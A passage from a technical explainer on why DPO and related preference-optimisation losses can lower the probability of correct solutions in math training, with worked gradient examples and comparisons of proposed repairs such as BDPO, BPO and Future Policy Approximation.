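| Falcon2-11B, GSM8K (Lahlou and colleagues) | 58.9 | 56.4 (IPO) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five tests (Sun and colleagues) | 41.0 | 43.1 (IPO) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, seven tests (Oh and colleagues) | 47.9 | 44.8 (A*-PO) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, seven tests (Oh and colleagues) | 45.6 | 46.0 (A*-PO) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, seven tests (Oh and colleagues) | 29.7 | 29.6 (A*-PO) |

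DPO solved 33 more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems than IPO did, a gap too small to rule out chance. Still, with labels that were certain by construction, DPO improved on the SFT model by 3.5 points and IPO by only 1.0.

The A*-PO results are weaker evidence about labels that are certain than they seem, because the method's target is finite but almost unreachable. Oh and colleagues set the constant that scales the log-ratios to 0.001. If a correct and an incorrect solution differ by 1 in reward, the target log-ratio gap is 1,000. For two 300-token solutions, a typical token in the incorrect one would have to become about 28 times less probable relative to the correct one. While the gap is still far below 1,000, the gradient's weight would be nearly constant, as in training without a weight.

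*Step-KTO* (2025) also reports a poor result for IPO, but doesn't include plain DPO for comparison. After one round of training an 8-billion-parameter model, IPO scored 52.6 per cent on MATH500, against 55.8 for SimPO, 56.2 for KTO and 58.2 for Pang and colleagues' combination of DPO with an NLL term. The differences are uncertain because the test has only 500 problems. Unlike IPO, the other three losses have no finite optimum. SimPO's target margin shifts its gradient weights but doesn't stop the margin from growing. IPO may have scored low because its fixed target stops training too early on long solutions. A 300-token incorrect solution reaches a gap of 10 when each token becomes only 3.3 per cent less probable.

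None of these comparisons includes label smoothing, which would test the effect of a finite target more cleanly than IPO does. IPO also changes each pair's weight at every margin, so its results mix the two effects. Smoothing with a small ε leaves DPO's weights almost unchanged until the margin approaches its target.

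## Why do correct solutions become less probable, and does it matter?

Doubling DPO's learning rate turned a large gain on Qwen3-4B-Base into a loss. Interference between the two solutions in a pair might explain such a sudden change, whereas slowly growing margins don't. Both solutions answer the same problem, often with the same symbols and phrases, and the model computes their probabilities with the same parameters, so a step that makes the incorrect solution less probable can also make the correct one less probable.

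Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, named this coupling gradient entanglement and worked out when it lowers the probability of the chosen response. (Theirs is not the team that developed HyPO.)

### One step on one pair

Write a for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and b for the gradient of the rejected one's. A plain gradient step on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

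C × (a − b), where C = ηβσ(−βΔ)

and η is the learning rate. If the step is small, it changes a log-probability by roughly the inner product of that log-probability's gradient with the change in the parameters. To get the inner product of two gradients, a · b, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing ones. This gives

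change in log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C × (‖a‖² − a · b)

change in log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C × (a · b − ‖b‖²)

where ‖a‖² is the inner product of a with itself, or its squared length. If a · b were zero, the chosen response would always rise and the rejected one would always fall. A positive inner product works against both changes, and the result depends on its size.

| Inner product a · b | Chosen response | Rejected response |
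|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Between them, with the rejected gradient longer | falls | falls further |
| Between them, with the chosen gradient longer | rises further | rises |

The chosen response cannot fall while the rejected one rises, because an inner product never exceeds the larger of the two squared lengths.

Suppose the chosen gradient has squared length 4, the rejected gradient has squared length 9, and their inner product is 5. The chosen log-probability then changes by (4 − 5)C = −C and the rejected one by (5 − 9)C = −4C. Both responses become less probable, but the gap between their log-probabilities grows by 3C, so the loss falls. An SFT step on the chosen response alone would have raised its log-probability.

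The chosen response's probability falls only if the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is greater than the length of the chosen gradient divided by that of the rejected one, ‖a‖/‖b‖. In the example, the cosine is 5/(2 × 3), or 0.83, and the ratio is 2/3. If the gradients were equally long, the ratio would be 1, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. The probability therefore falls only when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected gradient is longer. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer.

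The sigmoid weight, which is part of C, can't prevent this because it scales both changes by the same positive number. As the weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.018, the two changes shrink from −0.5 and −2 to −0.018 and −0.072 (leaving out the factor ηβ), but they keep their signs and ratio. IPO's weight turns negative when the gap exceeds its target, and in this example the reversed step would make both responses more probable.

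Off-RL and SimPER weight the two solutions separately, so they can change the outcome. Suppose the solutions are equally long, and the correct one has a normalised probability of 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.6. The change in the correct solution's log-probability is then proportional to 0.9 × 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 0.6, a rise. If the probabilities are reversed, the result is 0.6 × 4 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.1, a fall. With these gradients, the correct solution gains probability only if its normalised probability is more than 1.25 times the incorrect one's. It loses probability whenever the model ranks the pair wrongly, or ranks it correctly by too small a ratio.

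These formulas describe a small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair. A real batch contains other pairs whose gradients also affect the probabilities of the two solutions, and AdamW rescales every parameter's gradient before the step. The formulas explain how both probabilities can fall together, but they don't predict how far they fall in an actual run.

### Which tokens pull the solutions together

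The gradient of a response is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and different tokens contribute to the entanglement in different ways. Yuan and colleagues first consider responses of one token each, with training confined to the model's last layer. That layer computes the logits from a hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. If the model spreads its probability equally over M possible tokens, then

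a · b = −‖h‖²/M and ‖a‖² = ‖b‖² = ‖h‖²(M − 1)/M

With ten possible tokens and ‖h‖² = 1, the inner product is −0.1 and the squared lengths are 0.9. The chosen token's log-probability therefore changes by (0.9 + 0.1)C = C, and the rejected token's by −C. So where two solutions choose different tokens, the update makes the chosen token more probable and the rejected one less probable, as intended.

The tokens that both solutions share after that point can make the correct one less probable. Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution differ in one number and then continue with the same words. A model often assigns those words a higher probability after the correct number, say 0.9 against 0.6. Less probable tokens have larger gradients, so the loss lowers a shared word's logit in the incorrect solution more than it raises it in the correct one. If only one other word is possible at each position,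 and a change to the logits in one solution carries over fully to the other, each shared word's log-probability in the correct solution falls by 0.06. The differing number's log-probability rises by 1 if both numbers were equally likely. Seventeen shared words cancel that gain, and a longer shared ending lowers the correct solution's probability overall.

In a real model the two contexts produce different hidden states, so a change in one carries over only partly to the other. Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction with GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model, on labelling the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the right label and the rejected one the wrong label. DPO raised the chosen log-probability when the responses were single words. The log-probability fell when both responses ended in "sentiment", and fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".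 The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while for some words shared by both responses, the two gradients had a cosine close to 1.

The pattern fits the theory, but the formula's prediction was wrong in the experiments with shared endings. The measured inner products stayed below the threshold at which the chosen log-probability should fall, yet it fell anyway. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation may be too loose.

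### How strong is the entanglement in mathematics?

Oh and colleagues compared mathematics with two other kinds of data by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on solutions to MATH problems, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and on IMDb film reviews, where each response is the single word "Positive" or "Negative". They then measured the angle between the updates from preferred and dispreferred responses. Training follows the gradient of the preferred response and goes against that of the dispreferred one, so opposed updates mean aligned gradients. The updates were far more opposed on MATH than on either of the other datasets. The gradients of incorrect MATH solutions were also consistently longer than those of correct ones, so MATH met both conditions for correct solutions to become less probable.

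The datasets differ in length and source as well as subject, so the comparison does not show that mathematics itself is responsible. Responses range from one token for IMDb to moderately long dialogues and long MATH solutions, and two long texts have more opportunity to share tokens. A Qwen model generated the MATH solutions, whereas the dialogues and reviews came with their original responses. Two samples from one model tend to resemble each other in style whatever the subject. A fairer test would match the datasets for length and source.

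### Do the gradients of improbable solutions explode?

Oh and colleagues explain the longer gradients of incorrect solutions by stating that the length of ∇log π(y | x) is proportional to 1/π(y | x). If so, as training lowers an incorrect solution's probability, its gradient would grow and lower the probability even faster.

Xiao and colleagues made the same argument for SimPER, which overstates the growth for the same reason. A token's log-probability has a derivative of only 1 − p with respect to its own logit. The gradient also has an entry of −s for every other token, where s is that token's probability. The length of the whole gradient lies between 1 − p and √2 × (1 − p), depending on how the remaining probability is spread.

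| Token probability p | 1/p | Actual gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 to 1.27 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.00 to 1.41 |

As a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its gradient does grow, by about the same factor of nine as 1/p. Below 0.1 the gradient levels off, while 1/p keeps rising without limit. In the earlier example of a 300-token incorrect solution, the typical token's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.775. Each token's gradient would grow by a factor of about 2.25, but 1/π(y | x) for the whole solution would grow by a factor of e⁴⁵.

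The vicious cycle is therefore real but limited, at least for the logits. In the last layer, the same bound applies, multiplied by the length of the hidden state. Deeper in the network, the gradient also depends on how sensitive the logits are to the parameters, which can change during training. A low probability alone could not produce the sudden spikes in gradient length that Oh and colleagues observed when one of their runs collapsed, but a change in this sensitivity could.

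A related argument treats the loss as a landscape over two probability ratios. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, write x₁ for the chosen response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ for the same ratio of the rejected response. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to each ratio and find that

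|∂L/∂x₁| / |∂L/∂x₂| = x₂/x₁

If the chosen response has become 1.5 times as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the first ratio is one third as large as the gradient with respect to the second. This suggests that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses faster than it teaches it to produce good ones.

The calculation is correct, but the imbalance depends on the choice of variables. The two derivatives with respect to the log-ratios have the same size, βσ(−βΔ). Lowering x₂ from 0.5 to 0.4 is a much larger proportional change than raising x₁ from 1.5 to 1.6, so it affects the loss more. Gradient descent changes the model's parameters rather than the ratios directly, and the factors x₁ and x₂ cancel in the parameter gradient, so the imbalance has no separate effect on the model.

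This landscape also cannot explain why chosen responses lose probability, because its downhill direction always raises x₁. Feng and colleagues remark informally that the two gradients would partly counteract each other if the responses were nearly the same, which describes gradient entanglement, but their paper contains no experiments.

### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, others must gain it. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the values that *Rethinking DPO* (2025) uses to plot the loss. A policy that gives them 0.2 and 0.01 has a log-ratio gap of 1.6 and a lower loss than the reference model. The combined probability of all other responses has risen from 0.5 to 0.79.

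In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for a decrease in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over a training run that reduces the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiments used one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. They trained each model to prefer one word to another and recorded the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten prompts. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. The outcome was worse when the two words had similar meanings. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of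 "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" much more probable.

Yuan and colleagues prove that a preferred single token always gains probability when the hidden state is fixed and only the last layer is trained. Razin and colleagues also let the hidden state change, so the two results don't contradict each other. The last layer stores a vector for every token, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

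A toy example with one dimension shows the effect. Let the vectors be 2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = +1. The logit of "Yes" then rises by 2, while those of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2. If "No" had a probability of 0.85, "Yes" 0.1 and "Never" 0.05, the log-probability of "No" changes at a rate of −0.25 and that of "Yes" at +2.75. The model has learned to rank "No" above "Never" by moving towards agreement. (The token vectors change at the same time, which pushes "No" back up, so the net result depends on the sizes of both effects.)

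For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar two responses look to the model. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H⁻ the corresponding sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen log-probability to fall, a · b > ‖a‖², with sums of hidden states in place of gradients. A developer can compute it by running the model once over the data, without training.

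The score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues selected groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of similarity and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict how far the probability fell.

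The failure of edit distance counts against the shared-token explanation but does not refute it. Two general-purpose answers may share few exact passages, so edit distance might be more informative for mathematical solutions. The CHES score also tends to rise when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because the hidden states of different responses nearly always have positive inner products. Long incorrect solutions could therefore cause displacement even if they shared little wording with the correct ones.

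In an idealised analysis of DPO, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that a gradient step raises a response's probability if the response truly wins more often than the model's implicit rewards imply. When an answer check supplies the labels, the correct solution always beats the incorrect one, so it meets this condition at any finite margin. By this rule alone, correct solutions should become more probable. Something else must therefore lower their probability, which also points to shared parameters.

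### What happens when training pushes down an unlikely response

The squeezing effect, which *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) credits to Ren and colleagues, is another explanation of where the probability goes. It depends on how unlikely the rejected response already is. Suppose a model can choose among four tokens, and one gradient step of size 1 on the logits lowers the log-probability of the rejected token. That token's logit falls by 1 − p, where p is its probability. Every other token's logit rises by that token's own probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase.

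| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.687 | 0.440 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.254 | 0.443 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.022 |

Lowering the probability of the likely token A frees probability for all the others. When the update lowers the unlikely token D instead, it frees almost none, yet A gains 0.087, nearly all of it from B and C. If B were the first token of a correct solution, it would lose probability even though the update targeted D.

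DPO also pushes the chosen response up. Where the two responses choose different tokens in the same context, the side effects of the two pushes cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls by the same amount, and the other logits do not change. Squeezing therefore matters after the two solutions diverge, because DPO then pushes the incorrect solution down in contexts where its push on the correct solution has no direct effect.

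As DPO makes rejected responses less probable, squeezing gets stronger. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a model's confidence in most responses decayed much faster during DPO than during SFT at the same learning rate, which suggests a general downward push. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, SFT steadily raised the log-probability of preferred programs, averaged across 500 training examples, while DPO lowered it for both preferred and dispreferred programs.

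The sigmoid weight should limit squeezing because it shrinks as the rejected response becomes less probable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, argues that this effect is often too weak when the rejected response is an "easy negative", meaning one that the model already gives a low probability. This is plausible for DPO, where every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however improbable its rejected response.

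Squeezing moves more probability to the model's most likely solution. In mathematics, this raises the chance that a sampled solution is right if the most likely one is correct, and makes the error more frequent if it is wrong.

### How accuracy can rise while correct solutions fall

Accuracy depends on the combined probability of all correct solutions, but the dataset contains only a few of them, each with a tiny probability. Suppose the reference model writes ten correct solutions to a problem, each with a probability of 0.05, and is wrong half the time. After training, the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.81 and the other nine 0.01 each. Accuracy has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, but nine of the ten correct solutions are a fifth as probable as before, and the average log-ratio across all ten is −1.17.

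In general, if A is the accuracy before training and A′ the accuracy afterwards, the average log-ratio of the correct solutions the reference model would write is

log(A′/A) − D

where D is the KL divergence between the reference model's mix of correct solutions and the policy's. In the example, log(A′/A) is 0.59 and D is 1.76. Even a large gain in accuracy adds little to the first term, while D can easily reach 5 or 10 for solutions of hundreds of tokens. A fall in the average log-probability of correct solutions is therefore no proof of harm. It can instead mean that the model has settled on fewer ways of solving the problem, which might lower its chance of success over many varied attempts.

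A similar argument explains why falls are so common in practice. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by DPO's developers, shows that the choice of reference model can cause implicit rewards to decline during training. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises the reasoning. If a developer first runs SFT on the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio over such samples equals minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. In the earlier two-response example, where the policy moves from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, this average is −0.22.

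When an answer check selects the pairs, correct solutions can still become more probable, as they would in the two-response example. The reference model's samples then include both correct and incorrect solutions, and only the average over all of them has to fall.

Experiments on general tasks also suggest that a moderate fall in the probability of responses can help. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and Locatelli, 2024) found that, under DPO, IPO and similar methods, higher probabilities went with better recall of factual patterns, while slightly lower ones tended to improve the variety of outputs and performance on unfamiliar prompts. A fall became harmful when it went too far.

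Shi and colleagues identify two warning signs in the k most likely next tokens. One is a decrease in their entropy, which means that the model is concentrating on fewer of them. The other is a decrease in their combined probability, which means that less likely tokens are gaining probability. This second change could be particularly damaging in mathematics, where a single wrong digit can spoil the answer. If the top tokens together have a probability of 0.999, a 300-token solution sampled without adjustment will contain at least one unlikely token about a quarter of the time. At 0.99, it will contain three on average. But the findings come from general alignment tasks, so the same moderate fall may not improve mathematical reasoning.

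*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effect of DPO's push towards chosen responses from that of its push against rejected ones. It suggests that the push against rejected responses may contribute to DPO's advantage over SFT on unfamiliar data, although the accompanying test measures win rates, not mathematical accuracy.

### Does the fall cause the collapse?

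The most direct evidence of harm in mathematics comes from Oh and colleagues, who continued an Off-RL run well beyond the usual stopping point. The log-probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions fell together, and accuracy on MATH500 dropped clearly at about 14,000 steps. They also show an abrupt collapse under Off-RL for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and cite earlier work that found the same problem with DPO.

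The log-probabilities had been falling long before accuracy dropped, so the timing does not show that falling probabilities by themselves reduce accuracy. In runs of normal length, correct solutions lost probability under Off-RL too, yet it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy from 38.8 to 46.3 per cent. The main experiments allowed at most three passes over the data, or at most about 4,300 steps with batches of 64 solutions. If the long run used the same data and batches, it collapsed after more than nine passes. Collapse is a risk of excessive training, but it cannot explain why some runs that stopped much earlier gained so little.

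A long run also can't show that the fall in the probability of correct solutions caused the collapse. Anything else that changes steadily with training, such as overfitting to the same few solutions, will correlate with the collapse at step 14,000 too. Experiments that deliberately alter the fall give better evidence.

In one experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, Oh and colleagues made the probability of correct solutions fall faster. They replaced the weight on each correct solution, normally its current probability, with a forecast of its probability later in training. Because correct solutions were already becoming less probable, the forecasts were lower than the current probabilities, which weakened the upward push on these solutions. The probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions both dropped steeply, and average accuracy ended at 18.6 per cent, about 20 points below the untrained model.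 This is consistent with the fall being harmful, but the change also removed much of the training signal from correct solutions, which could itself have lowered accuracy.

Two changes that should reduce the fall in correct solutions' probability did not clearly improve accuracy. Halving the penalty on incorrect solutions reduces its downward effect on correct ones. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and equal weights, the change for the chosen solution would go from −1 to 4 − 2.5 = +1.5. But halving the penalty lowered Off-RL's average accuracy from 46.3 to 45.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. An NLL term is meant to raise the probability of correct solutions directly, but DPO without the term did better on the same model.

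Another experiment penalised the policy whenever it lowered the probability of solutions sampled from the reference model. The average score rose to 48.4 per cent, with gains of 5.0 points on MATH500 and 6.8 on Math-Perturb, but the GSM8K score fell by 10.2 points, almost to its level before training. The penalty applies to incorrect samples as well as correct ones, so it limits how far the policy moves overall and does not isolate the effect of correct solutions becoming less probable.

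Razin and colleagues found a clearer case of damage outside mathematics, when they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They trained it on pairs of its own responses, and in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. When they kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, training raised the refusal rate instead.

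This intervention changed the data but not the loss, which strongly suggests that training on similar pairs caused the damage. But a mathematical pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution, which is closer to pairing a refusal with a harmful answer, and those pairs tended to have lower scores and were less likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may often be benign there. To learn whether it is benign in mathematics, researchers would need to measure the total probability of correct answers as well as the log-probabilities of the solutions in the dataset.

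## Can changing the loss protect correct solutions?

A developer can reduce displacement by choosing different pairs, as Razin and colleagues did for refusals. Most proposed repairs keep the pairs and change the loss. For any loss that pushes the correct solution up and the incorrect one down, a gradient step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction

u⁺a − u⁻b

where a and b are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and u⁺ and u⁻ are the strengths of the two pushes. In DPO, both strengths equal βσ(−βΔ). If a · b is positive, the small-step formulas for gradient entanglement give two conditions:

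- the correct solution gains probability if u⁺/u⁻ is above (a · b)/‖a‖²
- the incorrect solution loses probability if u⁺/u⁻ is below ‖b‖²/(a · b)

In the earlier example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, these limits are 1.25 and 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, so the correct solution loses probability. At a ratio of 1.5, the correct solution gains probability and the incorrect one loses it. At a ratio of 2, both gain probability, because pushing the correct solution up also raises the incorrect one. A change to the loss can therefore set the ratio too low or too high, and the limits differ between pairs.

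### Pushing the correct solution up

The NLL term in Pang and colleagues' loss adds a constant push on the correct solution:

L = L_DPO − (α/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x)

This leaves u⁻ unchanged and raises u⁺ to βσ(−βΔ) + α/|y⁺|. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a 300-token solution, the added term is 0.0033. The DPO term is 0.05 at the start, so u⁺/u⁻ is only 1.07. The ratio grows as σ(−βΔ) shrinks. With the example's gradients, the correct solution keeps losing probability until the margin reaches about 1.9. The correct solution then gains probability and the incorrect one loses it until the margin is about 3.1, after which both gain.

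In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, especially when training started from the SFT model. With the NLL term, this log-probability rose during training, and the gap to the rejected solutions still widened. Starting from the SFT model also lowered plain DPO's score, but DPO with the NLL term scored the same whether or not it started there.

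*Rethinking DPO* argues that the NLL term dominates training. It calculates that at β = 0.1 and α = 1, the term weights the chosen response's gradient at least ten times as heavily as DPO does. But this calculation omits the division of the NLL term by response length. With that included, DPO's weight for a 300-token solution is initially 15 times the NLL term's. The objection is stronger later in training, because the NLL weight doesn't shrink as the log-ratio gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows. At a gap of 40, it is nearly twice DPO's.

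With ρ⁺ for the chosen log-ratio, the DPO-Positive loss is

L = −log σ(β[Δ − λ max(0, −ρ⁺)])

While ρ⁺ is positive, this is ordinary DPO. When ρ⁺ is negative, the ratio u⁺/u⁻ jumps from 1 to 1 + λ. The penalty also shrinks the margin, which strengthens both pushes. *Rethinking DPO* uses λ = 5 and attributes this value to the method's developers. That makes the ratio 6, far above the upper limit in the example, so the incorrect solution's probability would rise too.

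The penalty can stop the correct solution's probability from falling, but it adds no incentive to raise it above its starting level. *Rethinking DPO* illustrates this with a small network that chooses among four responses to each of four prompts. DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability from falling but left it almost unchanged for one prompt, and some responses outside the training pairs became more likely.

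These repairs have not reliably beaten DPO on mathematics. The NLL term helped Llama 2, but Oh and colleagues tried four weights for it on Qwen3-4B-Base, and each gave a lower average than the worst of their three DPO runs. DPO-Positive beat DPO on only one of their three models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Oh and colleagues may not have given DPO-Positive a fair test. Their formula puts the penalty outside the factor β, so at β = 0.1 a given λ is ten times as strong as in the formula above. They tried λ = 5, 50 and 500, which correspond to 50, 500 and 5,000 in that formula. If their code matches the printed formula, even their weakest penalty was ten times as strong as the one *Rethinking DPO* used. The penalty would then dominate in every run, which could explain why their three averages on Qwen3-4B-Base hardly differ (44.6, 44.9 and 44.8).

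### Limiting the push on the incorrect solution

*Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded DPO (BDPO), which limits how much the loss can gain from making the rejected response improbable. In the DPO loss, it replaces the policy's probability of that response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. If q = π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x), the loss becomes

L = −log σ(βρ⁺ − β log(λq + 1 − λ))

Here λ is the policy's share of the mixture, usually 0.5. At λ = 1 the loss is DPO, and at λ = 0 it ignores the rejected response. If m is the new margin inside the sigmoid, the two pushes are

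u⁺ = βσ(−m) and u⁻ = βσ(−m) × λq/(λq + 1 − λ)

At the start q is 1, so with λ = 0.5 the downward push is half the upward one. When the incorrect solution has become a tenth as probable, the downward push is an eleventh of the upward one. For a 300-token solution, this takes a fall of less than 1 per cent in each token's probability. On long solutions, BDPO therefore soon becomes close to SFT on the correct solution, and the downward push grows again only if the incorrect solution regains probability.

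The paper also proves a lower bound on the correct solution's probability. The margin starts at 0 and cannot become negative unless the loss rises above its starting value. A non-negative margin requires ρ⁺ to be at least log(λq + 1 − λ), which is never below log(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, the correct solution keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the bound is not guaranteed for those pairs.

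The evidence on mathematics comes from one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on a collection of reasoning problems called UltraInteract. BDPO scored 29.9 per cent on GSM8K, against 29.0 for DPO-Positive, 27.5 for DPO and 26.9 for DPO with an NLL term. Each figure comes from a single run. BDPO's lead over DPO is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain it. BDPO also came first in instruction-following tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the paper gives no mathematics score for that model.

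Sun and colleagues' BPO goes further and pushes on only one solution at a time. It replaces the margin with

min(r⁺, −αr⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the correct and incorrect solutions. If r⁺ is the smaller of the two terms, only the correct solution gets a push, with u⁺ = βw(r⁺), where w is the weight function of the chosen loss. Otherwise only the incorrect solution does, with u⁻ = αβw(−αr⁻). A smaller α reduces the pressure on the incorrect solution.

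The table compares the pushes at the start of training with those in the earlier worked example, where the pair's log-ratios had fallen to −5 and −45. The calculations use β = 0.1 and 300 tokens per solution.

| | Start: u⁺ | Start: u⁻ | Later: u⁺ | Later: u⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| DPO with NLL term (α = 1) | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.0051 | 0.0018 |
| DPO-Positive (λ = 5) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
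| BDPO (λ = 0.5) | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.061 | almost 0 |
| BPO, logistic (α = 0.3) | 0 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0 |

In the worked pair, adding the NLL term nearly triples DPO's upward push, and each of the other three losses gives a push at least 30 times as strong as DPO's.

With the hinge loss, BPO keeps raising the implicit reward of a chosen solution until it reaches 1, a target that correct solutions cannot all meet. Averaged over the correct solutions that the reference model would write, the log-ratio cannot exceed log(A′/A). In the earlier example, where accuracy rose from 50 to 90 per cent, this limits the average implicit reward to 0.059 at β = 0.1. Sun and colleagues show the rewards of the chosen solutions rising throughout training and treat this as a success. Beyond the limit, however, the model can only be favouring the particular solutions in its training set over other correct ones.

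BPO achieved its headline score of 46.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the hinge loss. With DPO's logistic loss and the same α of 0.3, it scored 44.5 per cent, 3.5 points above DPO but level with SFT and DPO-Positive. BPO's margin also raised scores with the other four losses that Sun and colleagues tried, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, but the smaller gains amount to only about one AIME problem.

BPO's advantage over DPO is stronger on Sun and colleagues' other models. It beat DPO by 10.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10.1 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 6.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Without AIME, these gains are still 10.9, 9.3 and 5.0 points, whereas the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B shrinks to about one point. But if their settings trained DPO too hard, a loss that limits the damage would look better than it would against a well-tuned DPO.

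Yuan and colleagues, who named gradient entanglement, suggest dividing each gradient in a pair by its own length, an approach they call Normalized Preference Optimization. This could work because it makes u⁺/u⁻ equal to ‖b‖/‖a‖, which lies between the two limits whatever the angle between the gradients. In the example, the ratio is 1.5, and the correct solution's log-probability changes by 4/2 − 5/3 = +0.33 units and the incorrect one's by 5/2 − 9/3 = −0.5.

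This guarantee holds only for one small step on one pair, and other pairs in the batch can still lower the correct solution's probability. Normalising also takes more computation, because a developer must measure the length of each solution's gradient, while ordinary training computes only the combined gradient of the batch. If the gradients of the two solutions in a pair are nearly parallel, the normalised updates almost cancel, and the model learns little from the pair.

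### Acting before the damage

All of these losses weight their gradients according to the policy's current probabilities. Off-RL does too, since it weights each solution by its length-normalised probability. Oh and colleagues argue that by the time an incorrect solution has become improbable enough to lose weight, training against it may already have made the correct one less probable. Their method, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), instead weights each solution by a forecast of its probability.

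The forecast continues the movement that training has produced so far. At each position in a solution, let h be the policy's logits and h_ref the reference model's. The extrapolated logits are

ĥ = h + λ(h − h_ref)

and the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the forecast policy π̂. At λ = 0 it is the current policy. At λ = 1 it is the policy after moving as far again in the same direction, and at λ = 2 after moving twice as far again. In terms of probabilities, π̂ is proportional to π^(1+λ)/π_ref^λ.

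Suppose a token in an incorrect solution had a probability of 0.6 under the reference model and now has 0.4, and only one other token is possible at that position. The token's logit minus the other token's logit was 0.41 and is now −0.41. With λ = 1, the forecast moves this difference by the same amount again, to −1.22, which gives the token a probability of 0.23. If training had instead raised the token's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the forecast would be 0.77.

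The gradient that FPA follows for one solution is

R × (p̂(y)/|y|) × ∇log π(y | x), where p̂(y) = π̂(y | x)^(1/|y|)

This is Off-RL's gradient with the forecast p̂ in place of the current p. FPA treats the forecast as a constant when differentiating, so the forecast changes the size of each solution's gradient but not its direction.

In the worked pair, the probability of a typical token fell from 0.9 to 0.885 in the correct solution and to 0.775 in the incorrect one. The weights below assume that only one other token is possible at each position, and they leave out the common factor 1/|y|.

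| | Correct solution | Incorrect solution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-RL | 0.885 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| FPA, λ = 1 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.53 |
| FPA, λ = 2 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 2.53 |

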